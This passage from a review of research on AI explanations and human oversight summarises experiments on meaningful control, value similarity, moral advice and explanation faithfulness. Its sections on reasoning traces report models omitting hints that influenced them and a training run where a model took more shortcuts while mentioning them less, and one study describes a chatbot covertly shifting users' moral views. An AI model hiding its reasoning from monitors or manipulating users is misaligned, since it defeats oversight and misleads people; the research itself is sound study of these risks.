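Van den Bosch and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 21 people who had no medical background. They didn't compare explanations. Their aim was to measure "meaningful human control", roughly whether a person can make a system act on human moral reasons and answer for the result. They divided it into three parts:

- **Subjective control** is how far people feel in control. Participants filled in a questionnaire and said how content they were with four of the team's decisions, picked at random.
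- **Normative control** is how far the team follows the rules. The measure was the share of decisions that complied with the triage guideline.
- **Moral control** is how far the team follows the person's own values. Participants said beforehand whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect triage. Each decision then scored +1 if it fitted those answers, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it did neither.

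People's feeling of control didn't differ detectably between the rounds, even though the agent made every decision in one of them. Compliance with the guideline did differ, which a questionnaire alone wouldn't have shown. Compliance was highest when people and the agent divided the patients and lowest when people worked alone, though it wasn't detectably higher when the agent decided everything than when people worked alone.

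Overall compliance was only 54%, partly because of how the standard was set. A single expert, an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience, had judged the patients one at a time without considering how many beds were free. The hospital had more than three severely ill patients but only three intensive care beds, so nobody could comply fully. Participants also sent a very ill but fit patient to the ward to keep a bed for someone worse off. This was sensible given their instruction to do good for as many patients as possible, but it lowered their compliance scores.

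The measure of moral control failed more completely, with average scores close to zero in every round (−0.22 to 0.12). The autonomous agent scored −0.14, although the researchers had programmed it with the participant's own preferences. Illness and the shortage of beds may have outweighed those preferences. Van den Bosch and colleagues mainly blame their questions for being too blunt to make anyone reflect. This is a serious problem for the own-values standard, because a bad questionnaire can make people appear to ignore their values.

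### Possible consequences in a burning building

Neither triage study tested whether one explanation worked better than another. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, did, with 72 people who supervised a simulated firefighting robot. Whenever a difficult choice came up, the robot predicted how morally sensitive it was, on a scale from 0 to 6, and either made the choice itself or left it to the person. The person could overrule that allocation. For sending firefighters in to rescue someone, the prediction was

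M = 6.47 − 0.05R − 1.91L − 0.48N

where R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse, L is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold, and N is 1 if the victim is near the source of the fire. With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a distant victim, M is 4.47. Everyone worked with two robots. The cautious one handed over decisions above 3.5, so it would leave this rescue to the person. The independent one handed over only those above 5.0, so it would decide for itself.

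The standard came from a survey in which 54 people rated the sensitivity of such situations and said how comfortable they would be if a machine decided. On average, they became uncomfortable at a sensitivity of 4.2, so by this standard a person should decide on the rescue. Verhagen and colleagues accept that no threshold is objectively correct. Theirs also covers only who should decide, not whether sending the firefighters in is right.

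All participants saw the options, the allocation and the predicted sensitivity. One group saw only these. A second also saw how much each factor had contributed to the prediction, calculated with SHAP, and a third saw possible good and bad consequences of each option. People who saw consequences overruled the robots more often, mainly by taking decisions for themselves. Trust did not differ detectably between the three groups.

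With the independent robot, people who saw consequences took over more often once the sensitivity passed 4.1, while the other two groups showed no such rise. By the survey's standard, people who saw consequences seem to have judged better when to step in, rather than just being more cautious. The evidence is weak because it comes from a graph with about 25 decisions per point and no separate statistical test. Across all groups, people took over only 27% of the decisions that the independent robot should have left to them.

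The consequences, which the researchers wrote by hand, also added information that a chart of factors does not contain, namely what might happen to people in the fire. A rule or a plain list with the same consequences might have worked equally well.

Explanations had no detectable effect on overall human control either, but an effect was unlikely to be detected with the scoring used. Each participant's overall score was their lowest result on five measures, so someone with 0.4 for understanding the robot and 0.6 for intervening correctly got 0.4, and would still have got 0.4 if they had intervened perfectly. Understanding was most often the lowest of the five. Only 53% of participants noticed any difference between the robots, although one robot left 71% of decisions to them and the other left 19%.

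### Do shared values make people better judges?

An explanation that mentions values can also suggest that the AI shares the supervisor's values. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) asked 89 people to complete a questionnaire on ten values, then gave them advice from five agents on rescuing a hostage. All five agents reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, but the first appealed to the person's two highest values, the second to the third and fourth highest, and so on.

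The plan didn't work, because people rated the second agent's values as closer to their own than the first's. Someone may value independence highly in their own life but give it little weight in a hostage rescue. People did trust agents more when they *perceived* the agents' values as similar to their own, with a correlation of 0.46. But participants rated similarity and trust together, so they could have rated an agent highly on both because they liked it. No agent gave bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether perceived similarity made people less watchful.

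*How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examined choices about who should receive a kidney. An AI whose values differed from the person's had more effect on decisions overall, but when person and AI disagreed, people were more likely to give way to an AI with similar values. Both findings can hold if the dissimilar AI disagrees with people more often. For example, if it disagrees with someone in 40 cases out of 100 and the person gives way in a quarter of those, it changes ten decisions. If a similar AI disagrees in ten cases and the person gives way in 40% of those, it changes four.

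Shared values may make people more compliant, or people may comply more because an AI with similar values disagrees with them mostly on close calls, where they have little conviction.

Differences in values also matter more in some situations than others. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that advises whether to use protection when entering a building that may contain a threat. Using protection takes time, and going without it may harm health. If the loss of time and the harm to health are equal in size, someone who gives health a weight of w and time a weight of 1 − w should want protection when w × (chance of a threat) is greater than 1 − w. A person with a w of 0.65 and a robot with a w of 0.5 would both skip it at a 30% chance of a threat. At 70%, the person would want it and the robot would still advise against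 it. In the simulations, mismatched values likewise reduced trust mainly when threats were common. The simulated people judged advice by its outcome, so even a cautious person could lose trust in an equally cautious robot whenever protection turned out to be unnecessary. In an experiment with human participants, trust also benefited when the robot learned their values during the interaction.

If a supervisor's own values are the standard, an AI that shares them will be right more often, so trusting it more is reasonable. But that trust doesn't help the supervisor find the AI's mistakes. To learn whether shared values make people better judges or only more likely to agree with the AI, researchers could have an AI that shares a person's values and one that doesn't make the same factual errors, such as using a wrong blood type, and compare F on those cases. People who disagree about who deserves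 a kidney can still agree that a wrong blood type is an error.

### Moral advice with and without reasons

The experiments on moral advice come closer to isolating the effect of an explanation. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 165 people answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered alone. Some people joined a video call with six actors and answered after hearing four of them. Others first heard answers from a supposed AI, which was a set of recordings in a robotic voice, either with no reasons or with one or two sentences of reasons. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what people normally choose.

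The AI moved people more when it gave reasons. The average distance from the reference answers, where a lower number means more conformity, was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the actors. The last two did not differ detectably. However, the paper is unclear about what the reference answers were. It derives them from the control group, whom nobody had influenced, yet treats closeness to them as a sign of influence. It also says in one place that the scripted advice was based on duties, but suggests in another that the AI pushed people towards saving the greatest number.

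An earlier and larger experiment found no such benefit from giving reasons. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Before answering, each person read advice for or against pushing, with or without an argument, from either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor".

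| Advisor | Argument included | Agreed with advice to push | Agreed with advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 82% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 81% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 73% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 77% |

This design partly makes up for the missing standard. The third column gives H and the fourth gives F if pushing the stranger is right, and the reverse if it is wrong. Either way, d′ lies between about −0.25 and 0.25 in every row, so people as a group hardly distinguished right advice from wrong. This method works only for a question with exactly one right answer, and it describes groups rather than individuals.

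The arguments made no detectable difference to how many people agreed with ChatGPT's advice. But among those who followed the advice, the arguments raised its average plausibility rating from 3.49 to 4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6. Plausibility ratings alone would therefore have made the arguments look effective.

The two experiments may not conflict. In the trolley experiment, advice without reasons was already so influential that adding reasons could make little difference. Venerina and colleagues' participants heard one strange answer after another, and in interviews some of those who got no reasons dismissed the AI as badly trained. Giving reasons may have made the AI more credible. The arguments in the trolley experiment also came from ChatGPT in December 2022, and current models argue much better.

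### Learning from an argument or deferring to it

When people change their minds after an AI explains its decision, they may have weighed a consideration they had missed and reached a better-informed view. One participant who heard the AI's reasons had thought an option "categorically wrong" until the AI pointed out that the situation was ambiguous. But the reasons may instead only make the AI look competent, so that people adopt its conclusion without weighing the argument. Another participant in the same group said that the AI had fundamental principles built into it and probably knew more about morality than they did.

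Deferring to an adviser makes sense when the adviser has a good record. An adviser has no agreed record on moral dilemmas, so deference is harder to defend for them than for a quiz or a diagnosis.

Venerina and colleagues believe that people who heard the AI's reasons really changed their views, because 2.6% of their spoken answers differed from what they wrote down privately, compared with 56% in the group with actors. This is good evidence that they weren't just pretending to be influenced by the AI in front of others. But someone who defers to the AI in private will also write down what they said aloud, so the comparison can't distinguish learning from deference.

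The persistence of a change in moral judgement also doesn't show whether people absorbed an argument or just grew used to a conclusion. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and other scenarios with a neutral chatbot. Only the first chatbot changed their judgements, making them stricter or more lenient as instructed, and the change was larger two weeks later. Participants didn't notice that the first chatbot was trying to influence them, and they found both chatbots equally convincing.

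Distrust of AI doesn't seem to protect people from its influence either. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports four studies with 2,604 people, who were more averse to moral advice from AI than from humans. Even those who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human. Yet in the trolley experiment, ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as the moral advisor's did, even though those who followed ChatGPT gave it less moral authority than others gave the moral advisor.

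Several tests would separate the two readings. Researchers could give the advice without the argument. If it works just as well, as it did in the trolley experiment, the argument can't be what persuaded people. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people welcome any way out of a dilemma and justify their choice afterwards. Researchers could also keep the conclusion but replace the argument with a bad one, which should persuade people who learn from the argument less but make little difference to people who defer. A third test would present the argument without the AI's verdict.

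Testing people on new cases would show even better whether they learned from the AI's argument or deferred to it. Suppose an AI argues that a hospital should not consider marital status because it is unrelated to a patient's need or chance of recovery. Someone who learned from this argument should later apply it, without advice, to a patient's income, but not to a patient's fitness, which affects recovery. Someone who deferred would have no reason to change how they treat income.

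The simplest way to test whether people deferred to the AI or found its argument sound is to withdraw the AI's authority and ask the dilemmas again. Venerina and colleagues could have done this at the end, when they told everyone that the AI was a recording. People who had deferred would have had reason to return to their first answer, while those who had found the argument sound could have kept the new one and explained why.

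## Explanations that do not match how the decision was made

An AI might argue that a hospital should ignore marital status when it allocates beds. A doctor can learn from that argument even if the AI didn't use it to make its decisions. But a doctor who takes it as the AI's actual reason will expect the AI to treat married and single patients alike. If the AI doesn't, the explanation is unfaithful. Each form of explanation can be unfaithful in its own way, so the tests for faithfulness also differ.

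### Fitted rules that hold only for similar cases

The earlier model refuses only applicants who have both high debt and under a year in work. A method that fits a rule around one refused applicant might test the model only on similar applicants, all with high debt. Among them, the rule "refuse anyone in work for under a year" matches the model's decision every time.

In that example, the rule refuses the 20% of applicants who have been in work for under a year, while the model refuses only 10% of applicants. The two agree on 90% of applicants, but the model would accept half of the people the rule refuses. A useless rule that accepted everyone would also agree with the model 90% of the time. A fair test therefore needs cases unlike the original one, and separate agreement figures for refusals and acceptances.

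Even if a rule matches every decision a model makes, the model may not be using the rule's conditions. If nearly everyone who has worked only a short time is also under 25, a model that refuses young people will look as if it follows a rule about employment. Testers can check this by changing one fact and running the model again. If a 24-year-old with five years in work still gets a refusal, the rule is probably wrong about the model. This test can mislead, though, because a model may behave oddly when testers give it unusual combinations of facts.

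### Narratives that add causes

A narrative built from factor weights can be wrong if the weights don't reflect how the model made its decision, or if the prose misreports the weights. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to test the weights, called perturbation. Researchers remove or alter the factors in order of their supposed importance and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. If altering the "most important" factors changes little, the weights are suspect. But the result also depends on how researchers alter the factors, so different versions of the test can disagree.

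The other approach is to plant a known signal in artificial data, train a model on that data and check whether the explanation points to the signal. This assumes that an accurate model used the planted signal and not some other clue.

Software that compares the prose with the weights can't confirm a cause that the language model added. For example, the narrative for the refused loan included the claim that a new job may not last. A tester could change the application to show a permanent contract and see whether the loan is still refused. If the lending model has no information about contracts, it can't have based the refusal on how secure this job was. The claim might still explain why people in new jobs default more often, but it wouldn't describe how the model made its decision.

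### Reasoning traces that leave out what mattered

A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it could be part of how the model reaches that answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments on Anthropic's Claude models that tested this by cutting traces short, adding mistakes to them or paraphrasing them. If a model gives the same answer after losing half of its reasoning, the missing half probably didn't matter. If it gives the right answer despite an inserted mistake, the answer may not depend on that step. If a paraphrase changes the answer, the model may have relied on something in the exact wording that a reader wouldn't notice.

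These tests show whether the answer depends on the trace, but not whether the trace omits another influence. To test for omissions, researchers plant a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once with an added remark that, say, a professor favours option C. If the model chooses C only when the remark is there, the remark probably influenced it. Researchers can then calculate

disclosure rate = hint-influenced answers whose trace mentions the hint / all hint-influenced answers

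Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) summarises research by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. According to *Lie to Me*, another group found that reasoning models were much more faithful than models without a reasoning stage, but that group tested only hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. Other work reviewed there found that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. A lender therefore can't infer from a rate measured on exam questions how often traces about loans leave something out.

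Testers can also look for contradictions between traces. For example, they might ask whether one river is longer than another, then swap the two rivers and ask again. If a model answers "yes" both times and gives a coherent argument for each answer, it may have a bias towards "yes" that neither trace would show.

A supervisor who reads a single trace has little chance of detecting such influences. Readers find missing steps harder to notice than contradictions, and a trace that omits a hint may have no visible gap.

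### Training that hides shortcuts

Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful, even by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty meant to stop a model from getting high scores without doing the task properly also affected its written reasoning. This happened in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

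| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% fall is in how often certain words appeared, not in the number of shortcuts. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen much less discussion of shortcuts and might have concluded that the penalty was working. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, going by the 26% rise, 126 at the end, the number it mentioned would fall only from about 89 to 80, while the number it took without mentioning them would rise from about 11 to 46. This calculation is rough because the 26% refers to signs of shortcuts, not confirmed ones.

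In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A lender could have the same problem if it trained a system to write explanations that supervisors approve of, since the system might learn to leave out whatever they object to.

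### Stated values that do not guide other choices

When a system cites a value to explain one decision, its other decisions should be consistent with that value. If it refused a loan because it ranks avoiding unaffordable debt above giving access to credit, it should apply the same ranking wherever those aims conflict. The web agents described earlier, which cited universalism and then clicked on discounts, would fail this test.

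Cases that separate one value from another are hard to find. Refusing people with heavy debts is equally consistent with protecting borrowers and with protecting the lender's money. To distinguish the two, a tester could add a guarantor who promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. This makes the lender's money safer but leaves the debt just as unaffordable for the borrower. If the system then approves the loan, it was probably protecting the lender.

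If an agent stores its values explicitly, testers can also reverse the stored ranking and see whether the agent's choices change. If the choices never change, the ranking plays no part in the decisions. Either way, the test needs several decisions, because a supervisor who sees only one refusal can judge whether the stated value is good but not whether the system follows it.

### Four combinations of decision and explanation

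An explanation's faithfulness does not establish whether the decision is sound. In the loan example, a supervisor should respond differently to an unsound decision with a faithful explanation than to a sound decision with an unfaithful one.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decision | Accept it, and use the explanation to anticipate similar decisions. | Accept it if the facts and the policy support it, but don't give the applicant the stated reason. Report the mismatch. |
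| Unsound decision | Reject it, and check other decisions for the fault that the explanation reveals. | Reject it, and look for the fault elsewhere, because correcting the stated reason won't fix the system. |

Whether a decision should be accepted or rejected depends only on whether it is sound, but an explanation that does not match how the decision was made can mislead people about what to do next. Suppose a model refused an applicant because of a short time in work, but the explanation named debt. The refusal may be sound, yet the applicant could spend months paying off debt and then be refused again because of their short time in work.

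The supervisor doesn't know which combination they are looking at. They can check the decision against the payslip and the lender's policy, but testing whether the explanation is faithful to how the model decided usually means running the model on many altered cases. The organisation should do this testing before the system goes into use and again after each update.

### An early test of deliberately false explanations

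Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, tested whether false explanations reduce trust. They asked 99 people to imagine they were news reporters choosing headlines with help from an AI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, wrote the headlines in 11 styles. Some headlines came with no explanation, some with the model's account of its reasoning, and some with an explanation the researchers had told the model to make false.

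People's trust did not differ detectably between styles when they rated each response separately (p = 0.60), and most said they trusted the assistant. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed deliberately false explanations below ordinary ones but above a bare claim that the model had thought carefully.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that people may identify misleading explanations when they can compare them, but are poor at it when they see only one, as a supervisor normally does. The comparison with ordinary explanations is limited, though, because nobody checked that those explanations matched how the decisions were made. The headlines used in the experiment also had no right answers, so it measured trust rather than error detection.

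### Mismatched explanations in bird identification

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, used a task with right answers and tested all four combinations of right and wrong advice with right and wrong explanations. The researchers used a short test of bird knowledge to divide their 136 participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each person then identified 12 birds, three for each combination. For each bird, they named the species, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and answered again. The explanation was either a sentence about the bird's features or three photos of similar birds.

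An explanation counted as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even when the AI was wrong. This differs from being faithful, which means reflecting how the AI made its decision. The researchers chose the three photos by comparing features that a model had extracted from the images, so photos of three different species might accurately reflect a model's failure to distinguish them. The experiment shows how people respond when an explanation visibly doesn't fit the answer. People might find it harder to deal with an unfaithful explanation that fits the answer.

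The AI was right half the time. The first column below follows from the gains that the paper reports.

| Group | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, text | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Non-experts, photos | 8.3% | 43.0% |
| Experts, text | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts, photos | 45.8% | 55.4% |

Non-experts could barely do the task alone, so they depended on the AI. With photos, their final accuracy was 49.3% when the explanation matched the AI's answer and 36.7% when it didn't, mainly because mismatched photos made them less likely to follow correct advice. With text, the figures were 48.8% and 42.9%. The experiment can't show whether non-experts resist bad advice, because their first answers were so rarely right. If their right first answers were spread evenly, the 53 non-experts together received wrong advice after a right first answer only about 23 times.

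When the AI was wrong, experts who had started with the right species kept it 57% of the time if the photos didn't fit the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if the photos did. Three photos that fit the wrong answer seem to have made it look certain. With text explanations, the difference was 9 points in the other direction and not significant (p = 0.41).

Mismatched photos therefore worked as a warning. They also made experts 16 points less likely to take the AI's advice when it was right, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.10). Whether such a warning helps overall depends on how often mismatches accompany wrong answers. In this experiment, mismatches were equally common with right and wrong answers, so treating them as a sign of error couldn't help overall, though it might with a real system.

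Morrison and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. Some contained "definitely" and "clearly", some contained "might be" and "appears to be", and some contained neither. Tone had no detectable effect on how people used the advice, or on agreement in Park and colleagues' experiment. Each person in Morrison and colleagues' study saw only one explanation in each tone per combination, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. When asked about tone afterwards, 31 participants wanted it to match the AI's confidence, which would help only if the AI tended to be less confident when it was wrong.

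### How correct an explanation has to be

Real explanations are often partly correct, so Baer and colleagues tested explanations with different degrees of correctness, using a task where knowledge of the world couldn't help. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. The label depended on whether a peak (A) or a valley (B) had been added to one short stretch of the line. Each line also contained many random peaks and valleys that looked much the same. A coloured highlight showed which part of the line had supposedly determined the label.

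For one group, the highlight covered the correct stretch completely. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the correct stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap | Correct predictions | People who described the AI's rule correctly |
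|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The drop at 85% was inconclusive, since the data were consistent with anything from a 15-point loss to a small gain. Baer and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. But accuracy at 70% was already so close to chance that it could fall almost no further, so a steady decline that stopped at chance would produce much the same results.

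The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct highlights, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others did no better than guessing. The highlights showed them where to look, but they still had to work out the rule, and only 12 of the 23 successful participants could describe it. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right.

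These results apply to highlights, and errors in rules or narratives may have different effects. The simulated AI never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how well people could predict its decisions, not whether they could catch unsound ones. Baer and colleagues suggest that future studies vary the correctness of the AI and the explanation separately, to see whether people notice flawed reasoning when an explanation describes it accurately.

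People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to how well they predicted the AI's labels. Among those shown fully correct highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and those who gave higher ratings tended to predict somewhat better. That link mostly disappeared in the other groups. At 55% overlap, people predicted barely better than chance, but 37% still agreed that they understood the AI.

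## Side-by-side comparisons, and how the task and the supervisor change the result

No published experiment seems to have compared rules, narratives and stated values as explanations of the same decisions and counted how many unsound decisions people accept. The closest experiments compare rules or short texts with charts, examples and probability scores, and none includes a stated value. Most also change the explanation's content along with its form, but Siu and colleagues presented the same logical formulas in three formats.

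### Four explanations of the same loan advice

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications, each with 11 facts about the applicant and the loan. One group decided without AI help. The other five groups saw an AI's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four of these groups also saw an explanation.

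| Explanation | What people saw |
|---|---|
| Rule | An anchor rule as a table of conditions, with its precision and coverage |
| Factor weights | A bar chart of SHAP weights |
| Examples | The three most similar past applicants, with the AI's decision on each |
| Counterfactuals | Three altered versions of the applicant that would have changed the AI's decision |

Each participant practised on eight loans with feedback, then decided eight more without it. The AI was right about five of the second eight. The correct answers came from a public dataset, so participants had no payslip or lender's policy to consult.

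No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy at the strict threshold Cau and Spano had set in advance (p < 0.01). Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015), followed by factor weights (p = 0.035). Rules and examples showed no sign of a benefit.

The paper also reports how often people followed the advice on each loan. These are the averages for the 240 people who saw advice:

| | AI confident | AI not confident |
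|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.9% | 57.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 79.2% | 72.1% |

Across all eight loans, the hit rate (H) was 69.5% and the false acceptance rate (F) was 76.8%, so participants followed wrong advice more often than right advice. With only eight loans, that may reflect the particular loans more than people in general. Participants were right 52% of the time and would have scored 62.5% by always following the AI. The AI's stated confidence affected participants far more than any explanation did. High confidence multiplied the odds of following the advice by about 3.4.

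Counterfactuals looked more promising in a follow-up analysis. They appear to have more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. This reading assumes that the statistical model uses wrong advice as its baseline, as its labels suggest. It also makes the estimates for accuracy and reliance agree, as they should when there are only two possible answers and anyone who rejects wrong advice is right. Cau and Spano put more weight on the idea that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct advice. Either way, this was one of several exploratory analyses, and someone would need to repeat it before relying on it.

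If the benefit of counterfactuals is real, it probably comes from their content rather than their layout. Counterfactuals and examples looked nearly identical on the screen, with three rows of facts and the differences highlighted, yet examples had no measurable effect. People found counterfactuals harder to understand than the chart of factor weights, so a designer choosing by ease of understanding would have rejected the most promising of the four explanations.

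### Comparisons of trust and compliance

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) tested more forms of explanation than any other study cited here. Its 286 participants read short passages and answered multiple-choice questions with suggestions from a virtual assistant. One group saw no explanations, and each of the others saw one of seven kinds, including a decision tree with three true-or-false checks, a sentence naming the most relevant fact, and a sentence describing what would have to change for the second most likely answer to be right. The researchers wrote all the explanations, which kept the quality high but means that none came from a model's actual workings.

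People rated counterfactuals, sentences and past examples as more explainable than probability scores, but explanations made no difference to how often people complied with the assistant. Those who found the assistant more explainable also trusted it more and scored higher, though good explanations may not have caused the higher scores. Participants saw the right answer and their running total after every question, so those who did well may have rated the explanations more favourably as a result.

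One comparison in this study came close to testing form alone. Some people saw a table with the probability of each answer, and others saw a sentence with the percentage of experts who had chosen each one. In both, the numbers show how strongly each answer is supported, but the mention of experts adds authority.

A supervisor's opinion may strongly affect whether people follow an AI's advice. In a small experiment reported in *User Trust Towards an AI-Assisted Healthcare Decision Support System*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked 20 students to decide whether to follow an AI's advice on medication doses. Students complied 96% of the time when a medical expert supported the advice and 64% when the expert opposed it. They complied 84% of the time when the explanations were counterfactuals and 73% when they were ordinary sentences, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.06). They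 also trusted the advice more with counterfactuals. However, these counterfactuals described unwelcome consequences, such as needing more medication, so they may have worked partly as warnings. Tao and colleagues didn't report compliance separately for good and bad advice, so higher compliance could mean that students judged the advice better or that they scrutinised it less.

In an experiment with 274 people, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared AI advice alone with advice accompanied by factor-based explanations, examples or both. None of the three kinds of explanation improved reliance on any of the study's measures. People who saw examples relied more on wrong advice, even though the examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

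### Working out an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can work out an AI's goal from explanations that don't state it. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. The 100 participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, then chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

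| Explanation | Correct | Rated ease (1–5) | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heat map of what influenced its next action | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but they gave nearly twice as many right answers with the video. They rated the text and chart of expected rewards lowest, but got their second-best results with them. With the sentence, people who were "very confident" were right only 20.8% of the time, less often than people who felt neutral.

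Content explains these results better than form does. The video and the reward chart covered what the agent would do or gain over time, while the other two explanations covered only a single action. A step to the left is compatible with almost any goal. The reward chart did well mainly on one goal, losing a life. This was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could identify it from a minus sign, and they did so 50.5% of the time. They were close to chance on the other three goals.

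The heat map misled people. For each of the four goals, the answer they chose most often was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assumed the agent would look at the same things they would look at when pursuing a goal. A supervisor who infers an AI's priorities from its highlights could make the same mistake. A true statement of the agent's goal would have made this task trivial.

### The cost of checking

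Fok and Weld, who used the maze example, argue that whether an explanation helps with a task depends on whether it makes an answer quicker to check than to find. They compare this to a class of computer science problems whose solutions can take an enormous amount of time to find but are quick to check. One such problem is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no neighbouring regions match. Anyone given a coloured map can check it by looking along the borders.

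An explanation can help people verify one answer but not the opposite one. A highlighted route proves that a maze has an exit, but a route that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is none. For many tasks, including predicting whether someone will reoffend, Fok and Weld think that the usual kinds of explanation give people no real way to check the AI's answer. A list of influential factors reassures readers when it matches what they already believed, and when it doesn't, they can usually explain the difference away.

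In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022) argue that people follow wrong advice because they decide checking it isn't worth the effort, not because explanations inevitably make them complacent. They tested this with mazes and a simulated AI, varying the difficulty of the task and how much people stood to gain. According to Casolin and colleagues' summary, explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to understand, and people engaged with them more when good performance paid more.

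A simplified version of the argument shows when an explanation should matter. Suppose a supervisor can follow the AI, check its decision using the explanation at a cost of k, or work out the case alone at a cost of s. Let e be the chance that the AI is wrong and L the loss from accepting an error. If checking and working alone both catch every error, the explanation reduces the number of errors accepted only when

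k < e × L < s

Suppose working out a loan case takes 20 minutes, checking it with the explanation takes 10, and accepting an error does as much harm as an hour of lost work.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | e × L | Best choice without explanation | Best choice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 minutes | Follow the AI | Follow the AI |
| 25% | 15 minutes | Follow the AI | Check |
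| 50% | 30 minutes | Work it out alone | Check |

When half the decisions are wrong, as in many experiments, an explanation saves the supervisor time but doesn't help them catch more errors, because they would have checked the decisions anyway. When 5% are wrong, an explanation that halves the work of checking changes nothing, because the supervisor would check only if it took less than three minutes. An explanation could therefore pass a laboratory test and make no difference in an office where the AI is rarely wrong, or where errors have little effect on the supervisor personally.

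Fok and Weld support their theory by sorting 29 comparisons from published experiments. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either one alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not do better than either one alone. In the remaining three the pair did, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

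Four of the five successes used written reasons, and none used factor weights. All four were question-answering tasks, where a reader can compare a written reason with a passage or with known facts, so the successes may reflect the task rather than the prose. Written reasons were also used in three of the 24 comparisons where Fok and Weld saw no means of verification. Fok and Weld classified experiments whose results were already public, which could have biased their sorting, because it is easy to decide that an explanation allowed checking once you know that it worked. A fairer test would classify the explanations before the results are known, ideally by timing how long people take to check an answer with and without each explanation.

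### Law-school questions

Written explanations had their best result in these comparisons on questions like those in American law school admission tests. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 80 science and engineering students in four groups answered ten of these questions, each with a short argument and four options. The researchers chose hard questions so that the AI, ChatGPT-5, was right on six and wrong on four, and they paid students ten shekels for each correct answer.

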